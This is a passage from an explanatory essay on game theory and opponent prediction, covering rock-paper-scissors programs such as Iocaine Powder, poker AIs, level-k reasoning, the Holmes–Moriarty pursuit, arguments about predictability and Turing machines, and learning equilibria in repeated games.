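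Ann mustn't treat lucky wins the same way. Say she plays the equilibrium in the first round and, if she wins, always plays rock in the second. An opponent who knows this can play paper whenever she wins the first round. She wins it a third of the time, so her plan loses a third of a point on average against that opponent.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no move is a gift, because every sign breaks even against an equilibrium player. Ann therefore can't exploit Bob's fondness for rock without some risk, but she may be able to keep the total risk very small. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows how to exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk". A player's expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the match lasts, while the gains from a weak opponent keep growing. It is as if Ann set aside a single point to risk, departed only slightly from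 equilibrium at first, and departed further only as her exploitation succeeded.

### Poker programs that ignored who was playing

The most famous victories in computer poker didn't depend on modelling individual opponents. In 2017, Noam Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus won more than $1.7 million in virtual chips from elite professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Card Player. Between sessions, Libratus used its opponents' bets to repair weaknesses in its own strategy rather than to exploit theirs. Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games over 10,000 hands. Fortune (2019) reported that Pluribus had learned entirely by playing millions of hands against itself.

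Equilibrium play only breaks even at rock-paper-scissors, but it can win at poker because poker players often make mistakes that benefit an equilibrium player, such as folding a hand they should have played. The near-equilibrium program in Johanson and colleagues' experiment did not model its opponents and still beat all seven of the other programs. With six players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losses, because one opponent's mistakes can help another. The success of Pluribus is therefore an experimental result more than a consequence of theory.

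Another reason not to model strong players is that their weaknesses are hard to measure. Johanson and colleagues calculate that a player with an edge of 0.01 small bets per hand would typically need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. An opponent whose habits offer such a small profit will leave long before anyone can study those habits.

Exploitation is much more worthwhile against weak players. A60 lost 93 per hand to the near-equilibrium program and 2,170 to the program designed to beat it. Human professionals still have to choose between optimal play and exploitation. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* describes a player who has been trained to fold in the situation at hand, but who has noticed over a long tournament that the opponent bets too much on mediocre hands.

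Researchers have continued to add exploitation to programs that can already play safely. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes methods that revise a strategy during play while limiting how much it could lose. Its own method changes the program's strategy between hands and calculates the possible loss exactly, but works only in games small enough for a computer to solve. In full-sized poker, programs still need simplifications to make such calculations practical. By July 2026, programs did not need opponent modelling to beat professionals, but researchers were still studying it as a way to win more from other players.

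### Iocaine Powder and the art of second-guessing

Equilibrium play can't win a rock-paper-scissors tournament that includes weak players, because it only ties with them on average while others beat them. Darse Billings ran two such tournaments for computer programs, in 1999 and 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and entrants knew in advance that some programs would be deliberately weak. Dan Egnor's *Iocaine Powder* won the first, and Boing Boing (2002) quotes a report that it came first in all 25 runs of the open competition.

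The program is named after a poison in *The Princess Bride*, in which a Sicilian tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned. He does this by reasoning about what the opponent would expect of him. Egnor turned this reasoning into a procedure that starts with several simple predictors. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes one that guesses at random, one that counts frequencies, and others that search the match for earlier occurrences of the most recent moves.

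Each predictor then supplies six strategies. Suppose a predictor predicts that Bob will show rock. When the program applies the same predictor to its own past moves, as Bob might, the prediction is that the program will show paper.

| What the program assumes about Bob | Bob's move | The program's reply |
|---|---|---|
| He follows his own pattern | Rock | Paper |
| He foresees that reply | Scissors | Rock |
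| He foresees that one too | Paper | Scissors |
| He predicts the program's pattern and counters it | Scissors | Rock |
| He foresees that reply | Paper | Scissors |
| He foresees that one too | Rock | Paper |

The table needs no more rows because, with three signs, the next step in either half would repeat the first reply. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* calls the steps simple-guessing, second-guessing and triple-guessing.

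Every sign appears twice in the last column, so a prediction alone doesn't determine what to play. After each round, the program works out what every strategy would have scored so far in the match and uses the one with the best record. If Bob starts to foresee its replies, the strategies in the first row start losing and those in the second row start winning, so the program goes one step deeper in its reasoning without having to represent what Bob believes. This scoring is easier in rock-paper-scissors than in poker, where a player often can't tell what a different choice would have won because the opponent's cards stay hidden.

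Lanctot and colleagues had 43 programs, mostly from the first tournament, play one another. The table shows average points per match and the average loss to the most damaging opponent in the group.

| Program | Average points per match | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

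(The 9 points for random play are chance variation, since nothing can beat it on average.) Iocaine Powder earned about a quarter of a point per round and hardly ever lost a match by much. Phasenbott, which also switched between strategies according to their success, earned nearly as much, but one opponent could beat it regularly. Greenberg won the 2000 tournament by adding better predictors to Egnor's design. Iocaine Powder came third that year, according to ICGA's *Roshambo*.

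The small losses don't prove that Iocaine Powder is safe, because none of the other 42 programs was built specifically to beat it. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs against each of the 43, they usually found larger weaknesses. On average, the group member that did best against a program won only about 75% as much as the trained opponents could.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, write rock-paper-scissors programs and improve them by competing them against one another. The best set of programs averaged 160 points against the same 43 opponents and lost by 38 to the opponent it did worst against. A more powerful search for improvements reduced that worst loss to 25 but cut the average to 50. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs dropped out of the contest, so the search rewarded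 robustness against strong ones. Improving a program only against strong opponents does little to make it better at exploiting weak ones. Egnor knew that Iocaine Powder would face weak programs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Gemini. Google has also released stronger models since.

### When experts gamble on a novice's mistake

People also take more or less risk depending on the opponent they expect. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016) used a counting game that a player can learn to solve completely. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by making each pair of moves total four. If the first player takes one item, the second takes three. After two such pairs, one item is left and the first player has to take it.

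To give experts a reason to leave this safe path, Rampal paid 500 units for winning as the first player and only 200 for winning as the second. Losers got 50. Both players said which position they wanted, and the computer followed one player's choice at random. Someone who has solved the game can secure 200 by going second. Going first earns 500 if the opponent makes a mistake and 50 otherwise. If the probability of a mistake is m, the expected payoff from going first is 50 + 450m, which is more than 200 when m is above one third.

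Seventy-four participants trained by playing 12 rounds among themselves. The share who chose to go first fell from 78% in the first round to 3% in the twelfth. They then played eight rounds in a group with 80 novices, and knew whether each opponent had trained. In the first four of these rounds, the trained players were significantly more likely to go first against novices than against one another. They mostly kept to the solution of not going first when their opponent had also trained, so they had not forgotten it.

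They were right about the novices, but only briefly. The table shows the trained players' average earnings against novices. The last column is the share of games the first player must have won to earn that much.

| Rounds with novices | Going second | Going first | Games won when going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 194 | 216 | 37% |
| 3–4 | 193 | 107 | 13% |
| 5–6 | 193 | 85 | 8% |
| 7–8 | 200 | 64 | 3% |

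Even in the first two rounds, the advantage of going first was too small to be statistically reliable. After that, the gamble lost money because the novices had learned. The label "novice" described what an opponent had done before the session, and the trained players kept relying on it for a couple of rounds after it stopped being useful. Like the solvers in Berlin who earned no more than other people, they gained little from understanding the game better than their opponents.

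In a second experiment, nobody told the trained players which opponents were novices. Instead, the trained players watched each opponent play a 13-item version against a perfect computer, then played the same version against that opponent. They were more likely to go first against people who had lost to the computer, and this effect came mainly from players who had learned to beat the computer reliably. Throughout the mixed rounds, going first against these opponents earned at least as much on average as going second. A recent mistake may be better evidence of how an opponent will play than the label "novice", although the larger game was also harder, so novices took longer to learn it.

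Experiments with chess experts have given mixed results in another game, the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a shared sum grow. In equilibrium, the first player ends the game immediately. Rampal reports that Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found chess experts more likely to do so against one another than against students. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that experts playing one another behaved much like students. However, a player who lets the sum grow may be hoping that the other player will cooperate, as well as that they will make a mistake. The counting game rules out cooperation because only one player can win.

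### What each extra step of reasoning adds

A player who predicts an opponent also has to decide how deeply to reason. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij (2013) simulated players reasoning at different depths in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?*, measuring depth by orders of theory of mind. A zero-order player predicts from the opponent's past behaviour alone. A first-order player puts itself in the opponent's place and works out what a zero-order opponent would do. A second-order player considers that the opponent may be doing the same to it, and so on.

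De Weerd and colleagues matched simulated players that reasoned at different depths, or orders, in four competitive games: rock-paper-scissors, two variants of it, and a bidding game in which players can use each of their tokens only once. The players didn't know how deeply their opponents reasoned. Each made a prediction at every order it was capable of and gave more weight to the orders that had been accurate, so a deeper player could still treat a simple opponent as simple.

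The pattern was similar in all four games. First-order players clearly beat zero-order players, and second-order players clearly beat first-order players, but third-order players had only a limited further advantage. This limit doesn't seem to depend on ordinary rock-paper-scissors having only three signs, so that the fourth step in the cycle leads back to the first move, because it also appeared in a variant with five signs and in the bidding game, which has no such cycle.

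These results probably overstate how well deep reasoning would work against people. The simulated players were all built the same way, so a deep player's model of a shallower one had the right form. A real opponent may not fit any of the orders. In Buergi and colleagues' study, people who played against programs at known levels also earned less as the programs' level rose, although they still scored above chance.

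The simulated players could fall back on a simpler explanation, but a player committed to a deeper one can do worse than someone who hardly thinks. In the earlier example, Ann kept losing with scissors to Bob's constant rock, but she would have tied if she had copied him.

### Seeing tricks that aren't there

Overestimating how deeply an opponent reasons can also lead to false beliefs about their intentions. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of waving to a friend in the street who doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen you. But if you assume they were thinking about you, you may conclude that they chose to ignore you. If you reason one step further, you may suspect that they followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you.

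Alon and colleagues simulated how this could become costly in a repeated *ultimatum game*. In each round, a sender proposes how to split a sum of money with a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split it that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The simplest responsive sender doesn't model the receiver. If the receiver accepts an offer of 40%, this sender offers no more than that next time, and if the receiver refuses, it offers at least that much. A receiver who works this out can refuse a few early offers to get better ones later. But some senders make random offers, and refusing those has no effect on later offers.

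A cleverer sender can exploit this by making offers that look random. The receiver then concludes that refusing is useless and accepts even very poor offers. A receiver who reasons one step further knows the trick and can be sceptical of a sender who seems to act at random.

Scepticism protects this receiver from clever senders, but the receiver has no simple explanation for a sender who isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the simulations, such receivers wrongly concluded that honest senders were tricking them, overreacted and earned less. This harm occurred only when they believed the sender's actions were intentional.

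Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may sometimes come from applying too much strategic reasoning to innocent behaviour, rather than from a lack of theory of mind. Their simulations show that this mechanism can produce false suspicion and losses, but the study didn't test patients, so it doesn't show that the mechanism operates in them. The mechanism also requires a receiver who can't consider simpler senders. A player who considers every lower order of reasoning, like those of de Weerd and colleagues, has some protection against it.

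### Would evolution favor deeper thinkers?

Most experiments find that people stop after one to three steps of reasoning about an opponent. If each further step gave a player an advantage over everyone who took fewer, we might expect evolution to have produced people who reason much more deeply. The time and energy that thinking takes could explain why it hasn't, but several evolutionary models suggest that shallow reasoning could survive even if thinking took neither.

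Dale Stahl, who later helped to introduce level-k models, argued in *Evolution of Smartₙ Players* (1993) that a simple player who happens to have the right strategy does as well as a clever player who works it out. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if most of a population shows scissors because they expect others to show paper, a deeper thinker can win by showing rock. Someone who has always shown rock, without thinking about other players, wins just as often. If the effort of deeper thinking counts against a player at all, the simple player does better.

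Erik Mohlin reached a related conclusion for level-k players in *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (2012). Under plausible conditions, lower levels survive alongside higher ones. In the rock-paper-scissors population, if rock did well, people who show paper would soon have an advantage, and they may be at level 1. No level is best against every mixture of the others, so a level that is losing now may do well once the population changes. Mohlin extended the analysis to players who learn from past play and to those who can partly observe an opponent's level.

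The players in Stahl's and Mohlin's models have fixed levels. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (2014), instead simulated players who learn about their opponents as they play. They too found that evolution can favor limited sophistication even when deeper thinking carries no biological penalty. One reason is that deep players have to choose between more possible explanations for an opponent's behaviour, which keeps them from fully exploiting a simple opponent. In their simulations, cooperative games also favored less sophisticated players, so the depth that works best in a contest may be a disadvantage among people with shared goals.

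Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson make the clearest case for learning what other players want in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016). Players in their model keep meeting new games. Those who have learned what others want can use that knowledge in a game nobody has played before, while those who have learned only which move works in each game have to start again.

Learning an opponent's preferences can take much less experience than learning each game separately. In games like the earlier one with four boxes in a row, if each box can contain any of ten outcomes, there are 10⁴, or 10,000, ways to fill the boxes. Someone who learns each game separately would have to play them all, while someone learning how an opponent ranks the ten outcomes needs at most 45 comparisons between pairs. Robalino and Robson found that players who can learn others' preferences have a clear advantage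 over less sophisticated ones, even after a small penalty for the extra ability.

Stahl, Mohlin, and Devaine and colleagues therefore favor a mixture of shallow and deep players, while Robalino and Robson favor the more sophisticated ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a simple player can find the right move by chance in a familiar game but not in one that is always new. Robalino and Robson also explain why people attribute preferences to others, which is only the first step in recursive theory of mind. Their argument gives a good reason to think about what an opponent wants, but much less reason to keep adding steps of "I think that you think".

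## Can two equally good reasoners each outguess the other?

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story *The Final Problem*, Professor Moriarty wants to kill Sherlock Holmes. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he hopes to catch a boat and escape. As the train leaves, he sees Moriarty on the platform and expects him to hire a faster train. Holmes gets off at Canterbury, the stop before Dover, and watches Moriarty's train rush past.

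The economist Oskar Morgenstern discussed Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 article. Holmes gets off the train at Canterbury because he expects Moriarty to go to Dover. But if Moriarty is just as clever, he should foresee this and stop at Canterbury too. Holmes should then foresee that and stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that no amount of thinking could end the chain, and that someone would have to break it with an arbitrary decision. This was a problem for economists who assumed that everyone had perfect foresight.

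### Ending the chain with a random choice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to the story in their 1944 book and gave it payoffs. Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes at either station and loses 50 if Holmes escapes through Dover. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, the result is a draw, because Holmes is alive but still in England. The table shows Moriarty's payoffs, and Holmes's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

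| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

In every cell, one of the men would do better by changing stations, so there is no equilibrium without randomising. To find the equilibrium with randomising, let q be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty earns 100q on average by going to Dover and 100 − 150q by stopping at Canterbury. These are equal when q is 0.4. Now let p be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. He averages 150p − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100p if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when p is 0.6.

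In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes 40% of the time, and Moriarty's average payoff is 40. They end up at the same station with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern joked that Holmes was already 48% dead when his train left London. The most likely outcome, at 36%, is that Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury, as in Doyle's story.

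This ends the chain because there is nothing left to outguess. If Moriarty learns that Holmes will go to Dover with probability 40%, his expected payoff is 40 at either station, so knowing it doesn't help him. Still, neither man has predicted the other. Moriarty can't exploit Holmes, but Holmes has given up using what he knows about Moriarty. Holmes also needs a die or something equally unpredictable, because Moriarty may know him well enough to predict a choice based on mood.

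### Why both can't be one step ahead

Suppose that a level-0 Holmes simply stays on the train to Dover. The level-k steps then lead to these choices:

| Level | Player | Expects the other at | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holmes | | Dover |
| 1 | Moriarty | Dover | Dover |
| 2 | Holmes | Dover | Canterbury |
| 3 | Moriarty | Canterbury | Canterbury |
| 4 | Holmes | Canterbury | Dover |

A player who is exactly one level above the other gets what he wants. In Doyle's story, Holmes is at level 2 and Moriarty at level 1. Let h be Holmes's level and m Moriarty's. They can't each be one level above the other, because then h = m + 1 and m = h + 1, which gives h = h + 2. Both men can believe they are one level ahead, but at least one of them must be wrong. Reasoning at a higher level doesn't reliably help either, because a level-4 Holmes goes to Dover and meets a level-1 Moriarty there.

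A similar limit holds without any assumption about levels. If both players correctly predict each other's choice and best-respond to it, their choices form a Nash equilibrium in which neither randomises. The train game has no such equilibrium, so however clever the two men are, at least one must predict wrongly or fail to best-respond. In other games, both players can be right. If two people playing the two-thirds game each expect the other to name 0, both name 0 and both predictions are correct, but neither has outguessed the other.

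More computing time or private information can put one player a level of reasoning ahead of the other. The player who is ahead can change from round to round, but both can't be ahead in the same round. Giving the players different roles doesn't help, since Holmes and Moriarty already have different roles. Using a random device avoids the problem only by leaving no definite choice to predict.

### Playing against an exact copy

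Equally good reasoners needn't think alike, but suppose Ann and Bob do. They use the same decision procedure D, which is *deterministic*, meaning that the same information always leads to the same choice. They also have the same information I, and their game is symmetric, so both have the same options and swapping the players would change nothing. Ann and Bob therefore make the same choice, D(I).

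In rock-paper-scissors, the two reasoners tie in the first round and in every later one, because after each tie both have seen the same record of their own moves and the other's. If Ann works out that Bob is about to show paper and switches to scissors, Bob has made the same switch for the same reason. In the 11–20 game, they ask for the same number of shekels, so neither wins the bonus. The proof doesn't depend on how sophisticated D is.

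Several things can break the tie:

- *Private information* gives the procedure different inputs, so it can produce different choices.
- *Different roles* do the same. In matching pennies, Ann wants the coins to match and Bob doesn't. A procedure that ignored this would make the same choice for both and Ann would always win, but one that takes the role into account can choose differently for each.
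- *More computing time* may let Ann finish working out Bob's choice before the deadline and respond to it, while Bob runs out of time.
- *Separate random devices* let two copies of the same procedure make different moves.

Randomising breaks the tie without putting either copy ahead on average. If Ann and Bob follow the same procedure but roll separate dice, they have the same expected payoff, because swapping their names changes nothing. In a zero-sum game, their expected payoffs also add up to zero, so each must be zero. Private information likewise puts neither ahead on average if both are equally likely to receive it.

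Real opponents of equal ability are rarely exact copies of each other. Two chess players with the same rating can have different habits, and one may have studied the other's games, so this proof doesn't rule out one of them predicting the other.

### A person who refuses to be predicted

Copies fail to outguess each other because neither can reason further than the other. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that one determined person could defeat even a predictor with perfect knowledge. His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) calls a person *contrapredictive* if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between their options. Scriven thought such people were common "in cards, business, love, and war".

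Someone who wants to avoid being predicted can always choose at random. With n options, the predictor has a 1 in n chance of being right. But if the person knows what information the predictor has, they can do better by working out the prediction and choosing something else. This raises their chance of escaping prediction from 50% to 100% with two options, but only from 90% to 100% with ten, so the extra effort is worth less when there are more options.

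Scriven's proof starts by assuming that the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser has the same information and enough time to draw the same conclusion, so they know that the predictor expects A and choose something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

The predictor can't fix this by anticipating it and reversing the prediction, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. An onlooker might still predict that the chooser will do something other than A, but when there are many options, that leaves most of them open.

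One objection is that somebody we knew completely would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment anyone can try. A predictor with no special knowledge guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds the chance that none has matched is only 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that people can defy predictions they hear. But the proof depends on their being able to work out a secret prediction in time, and the experiment gives no evidence that they could.

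### Who has time to finish?

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 with *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They point out that the predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor also had enough time. Otherwise Scriven has shown only that this particular predictor was too slow. So the argument works only if both sides finish their calculations, even though each has to work out the result of the other's calculation.

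Suppose the predictor and the avoider each have to follow the other's reasoning to its end and then need one more hour. If the predictor has P hours and the avoider has A, both can finish only if P is at least A + 1 and A is at least P + 1. P would then have to be at least P + 2, which is the same kind of contradiction as with the levels. If each instead needed only ten hours plus half of the other's time, both could finish in 20 hours, but they would need shortcuts because they couldn't go through each other's reasoning step by step.

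Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both reasoners can finish the *Compatibility Premise*, and they see no reason to accept it. They compare the situation to an arms race in which each country's needs depend on what the other has. Accepting the premise is like assuming that some pair of arsenals would satisfy both countries. They also reverse Scriven's argument, saying that if the premise implies that even a perfect predictor must fail, that is a good reason to reject it.

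Without it, the outcome depends on who has more time. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the avoider never learns which prediction to defy, and the prediction succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, they can only guess.

The premise is easy to miss because two similar claims are true. For any given avoider, there could be a predictor with enough time to predict them, and for any given predictor, there could be an avoider with enough time to escape. Scriven wanted a single avoider who could escape every possible predictor, which doesn't follow from either claim.

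Scriven's own comparison with Gödel's theorem supports only the weaker conclusion. Gödel showed that every system of a certain kind contains some formula it can't prove, and Scriven noted that this doesn't mean there is a single formula that no system can prove. Similarly, every predictor may have some avoider it can't predict, even if no avoider is safe from all predictors.

Scriven could try to rescue the argument by giving the avoider unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Each would wait for the other to finish, so neither would ever stop and the avoider would never choose. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

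This reply seems right, and it means that predicting people is limited by who can finish reasoning first, not by anything essential. If both sides are equally fast, have the same deadline and lack a shortcut, neither finishes and both have to guess.

### Predictions that reach the person they describe

Another version of the puzzle doesn't depend on speed. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, and green if the prediction is red. A simple circuit is enough to build it. A predictor who must feed in a prediction before the box acts will always be wrong, however much they know and however fast they think.

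The predictor is playing matching pennies and has to show their coin first. The box wins because it moves second, so we learn little from this about whether one reasoner can outguess another. The result is more surprising as a claim about the physical world. In a *deterministic* universe, the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, so it seems that someone who knew enough could predict the box.

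Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Ismael argues that nobody inside a universe can know its complete state. Known facts settle the future only if nothing else could interfere, and a person could collect facts forever without learning that they had them all.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) argued that the paradox arises because the predictor is part of the universe. According to Takács's summary in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the prediction must also reach its subject, and the subject must defy it. An observer outside the universe who told nobody anything could predict without difficulty. If the predictor inside were going to announce green, the outside observer could foresee both the announcement and the red flash that followed.

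Victor Gijsbers (2023) disagreed. Suppose a program, Predict, could take the description of any machine and always correctly output whether it would flash red or green. We could then build a machine that runs Predict on the machine's own description and flashes the other colour. Predict would be wrong about this machine if it output a colour, and would also fail if it never output one. So no such program can exist.

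This machine works out the prediction for itself, so nobody has to reveal it. According to Takács, Gijsbers therefore holds that an observer outside the universe would also fail if they used a method that a machine inside could run. The proof has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

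Gijsbers's argument and Lewis and Richardson's are compatible. If Predict works by simulating the machine, it soon has to simulate a copy of Predict, which simulates the machine again, so it never finishes. But if the machine gives Predict one hour and flashes green when it gets no answer, a different program that can run for longer may predict the machine easily.

The proof therefore shows that every predictor fails on some machine, but it doesn't rule out that any given machine can be predicted. Takács goes too far in writing that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Rummens replied to Gijsbers in 2024 that the construction is artificial and has no bearing on people. The proof does at least rule out a prediction method that works on everyone able to use it.

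*Free Agency and Determinism* describes an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd that time limits change what can be predicted. Lloyd treated people making decisions as computer programs. No program can predict all of them if they may take as long as they like. If they must decide by a deadline, a program can predict them all, but some predictions will take longer than the decisions themselves. A general predictor with the same deadline as its opponents will therefore sometimes be too late.

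### Players as machines

Economists working on game theory ran into a similar difficulty. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complained that some games had at least ten serious candidates for the right definition of equilibrium. Binmore proposed studying how players reach their decisions, and modelled each player as a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Before choosing, each machine tries to simulate the other, which is also simulating it. Binmore concluded from this endless regress that no machine can be perfectly rational.

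A real machine therefore needs a rule for when to stop simulating and what to do next, but an opponent who knows the rule may be able to exploit it.

The regress doesn't arise in every game, because players can sometimes predict each other without simulation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can check that defecting is always better and expect any rational opponent to defect. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) studies two players who know each other's programs. Both can act rationally if they stick to a suitable set of solvable games and the opponent's program is rational too, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but no single program is rational on all of them.

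Repeated games are even harder. Nachbar and Zame showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that a Turing machine can follow some strategies that have no computable best response. A player might therefore know an opponent's program exactly and still have no program that plays a best response to it.

Some limits on outguessing come from logic, so better reasoning can't remove them. Two players can't each be one level above the other, identical deterministic procedures with the same information can't choose different actions in a symmetric game, and no program can correctly predict every program. But a player can still do a lot to predict a particular opponent, and the obstacles there are practical ones such as missing information or too little time.

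The endless regress also describes most real contests poorly, because people usually stop after a few steps of reasoning, long before they reach a logical limit. The limits begin to matter when both players try to stay a step ahead and neither has an advantage.

### Doing well without a prediction

A player who can't outguess an opponent still has to choose something. In *How to Play Out of Equilibrium*, Schlag (2020) looks for strategies that need no prediction. They should achieve what Schlag calls *beating the play*, which means doing at least as well, on average, as somebody who copied the other players, whatever those players do.

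Suppose two people are about to choose a and b, and Ann imagines replacing each of them in turn. Let u(x, y) be her own payoff when she chooses x and the other person chooses y. If she copies the person she replaces, she gets u(a, b) in one case and u(b, a) in the other. If she uses her own strategy s, she gets u(s, b) and u(s, a). Her strategy beats the play if, for every possible a and b,

u(s, b) + u(s, a) ≥ u(a, b) + u(b, a)

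She doesn't need to know what the others want, since only her own payoffs appear, but she has to regard the two roles as interchangeable.

Now suppose that one of the two people already uses s and the other uses some other strategy z. Setting a to z and b to s gives

u(s, s) + u(s, z) ≥ u(z, s) + u(s, z)

The u(s, z) terms cancel, leaving u(s, s) ≥ u(z, s). So s must be a best response to itself, which means that only an equilibrium strategy for a game against copies of oneself can beat the play. This gives a problem solver a reason to choose an equilibrium strategy without believing that anyone else will.

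In rock-paper-scissors, the only strategy that qualifies is to show each sign equally often. It earns 0 on average, and so does copying, because whatever one player wins, the other loses. "Beating" the play can therefore only mean equalling it. Against the earlier Bob, who shows rock half the time, Ann would still miss the 0.25 points a round she could win by predicting him.

The approach is more useful in some economic games. In *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, or 0 if output exceeds 1, and each unit costs a firm c. With n firms, producing (1 − c)/(n + 1) beats the play. With two firms and a cost of 0.1, that is 0.3 units. Schlag found that in laboratory data, this output earned almost as much as the best response to what people did.

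Other games have no strategy that beats the play, but a player can sometimes come close. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, Schlag recommends that each bidder offer n/(n + 1) of what the item is worth to them, where n is the number of bidders. Someone who values the item at $90 would bid $60 against one rival and $75 against four. On average over the roles, they would earn at most $15 less than by copying the others when facing one rival, and at most $3 less when facing four.

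The method fails when players need to coordinate. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. Copying everyone else is perfectly safe, so a strategy that beats the play would have to keep left when the others keep left and right when they keep right. No single strategy can do both, so a driver needs some idea of what the others will do.

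## Can rational players learn to predict one another from experience?

Players who meet repeatedly can correct their predictions as they go, so neither has to outguess the other from the start. For example, two drivers who meet on the same narrow road every morning can each learn which side the other keeps to. But each player's behaviour changes as they learn, which changes what the other has to predict. Economists have proved that rational players can still learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs meet one condition, though that condition is surprisingly hard to satisfy.

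### The grain of truth

In a repeated game, a *strategy* is a plan that gives a choice, or a probability for each choice, after every possible history of play. One simple strategy is to copy the opponent's last move. A player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy can start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using, and update it by Bayes' rule, as Ann did earlier with Bob's level.

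The positive result comes from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each knows their own payoffs, sees everybody's moves and maximises their expected payoffs, with later rounds counting for less. They needn't know each other's payoffs. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, the players' predictions become accurate and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. This condition is the *grain of truth*. Ann's prior satisfies it if it has the form

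w × (Bob's real strategy) + (1 − w) × (everything else), with w above 0

The weight w can be tiny. Suppose it is 1/1,000 and Bob's strategy involves no randomness. One thousandth of Ann's prior predicts all his moves correctly, so the probability she gives to his whole sequence of moves never falls below 1/1,000. Each time she gives the move he actually makes a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves. This can happen at most nine times, because ten halvings would bring it to 1/1,024. In every other round, however long the match lasts, she thinks his actual move more likely than not.

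(The theorem also holds under a slightly weaker condition, that Ann never gives zero probability to a set of possible matches that really has a positive probability.)

As the previous section explained, players who predict each other correctly and best-respond are in equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and players only learn what happens along the path they follow. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann may cooperate forever because she thinks Bob would punish her for defecting, and so never find out whether he would.

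A list of strategies can include a best response to any belief about which of them an opponent is using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Kalai and Lehrer gave for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. If Ann expects Bob to start defecting in round 20, her best plan may be to start in round 19, and that plan is also on the list. Once either player has defected, she expects Bob to defect forever, so she should defect too. The list has this property only because it suits this particular game.

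### A prior that leaves out its own best response

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996; journal version 1997) gives an equally simple example in which the condition fails. Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, in which Ann wins if the coins match. Each believes the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every time, and gives each possibility some probability.

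Either player could learn to predict an opponent who used one of these strategies. But Ann's best response is to pick a side for the first round and then keep showing whatever Bob showed in that round. She wins every later round if he always shows the same side, and loses nothing on average if he is tossing a coin. Bob's best response is to keep showing the opposite of Ann's first choice. Neither plan is among the three strategies the players consider possible.

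| First round | Every later round | Winner of the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
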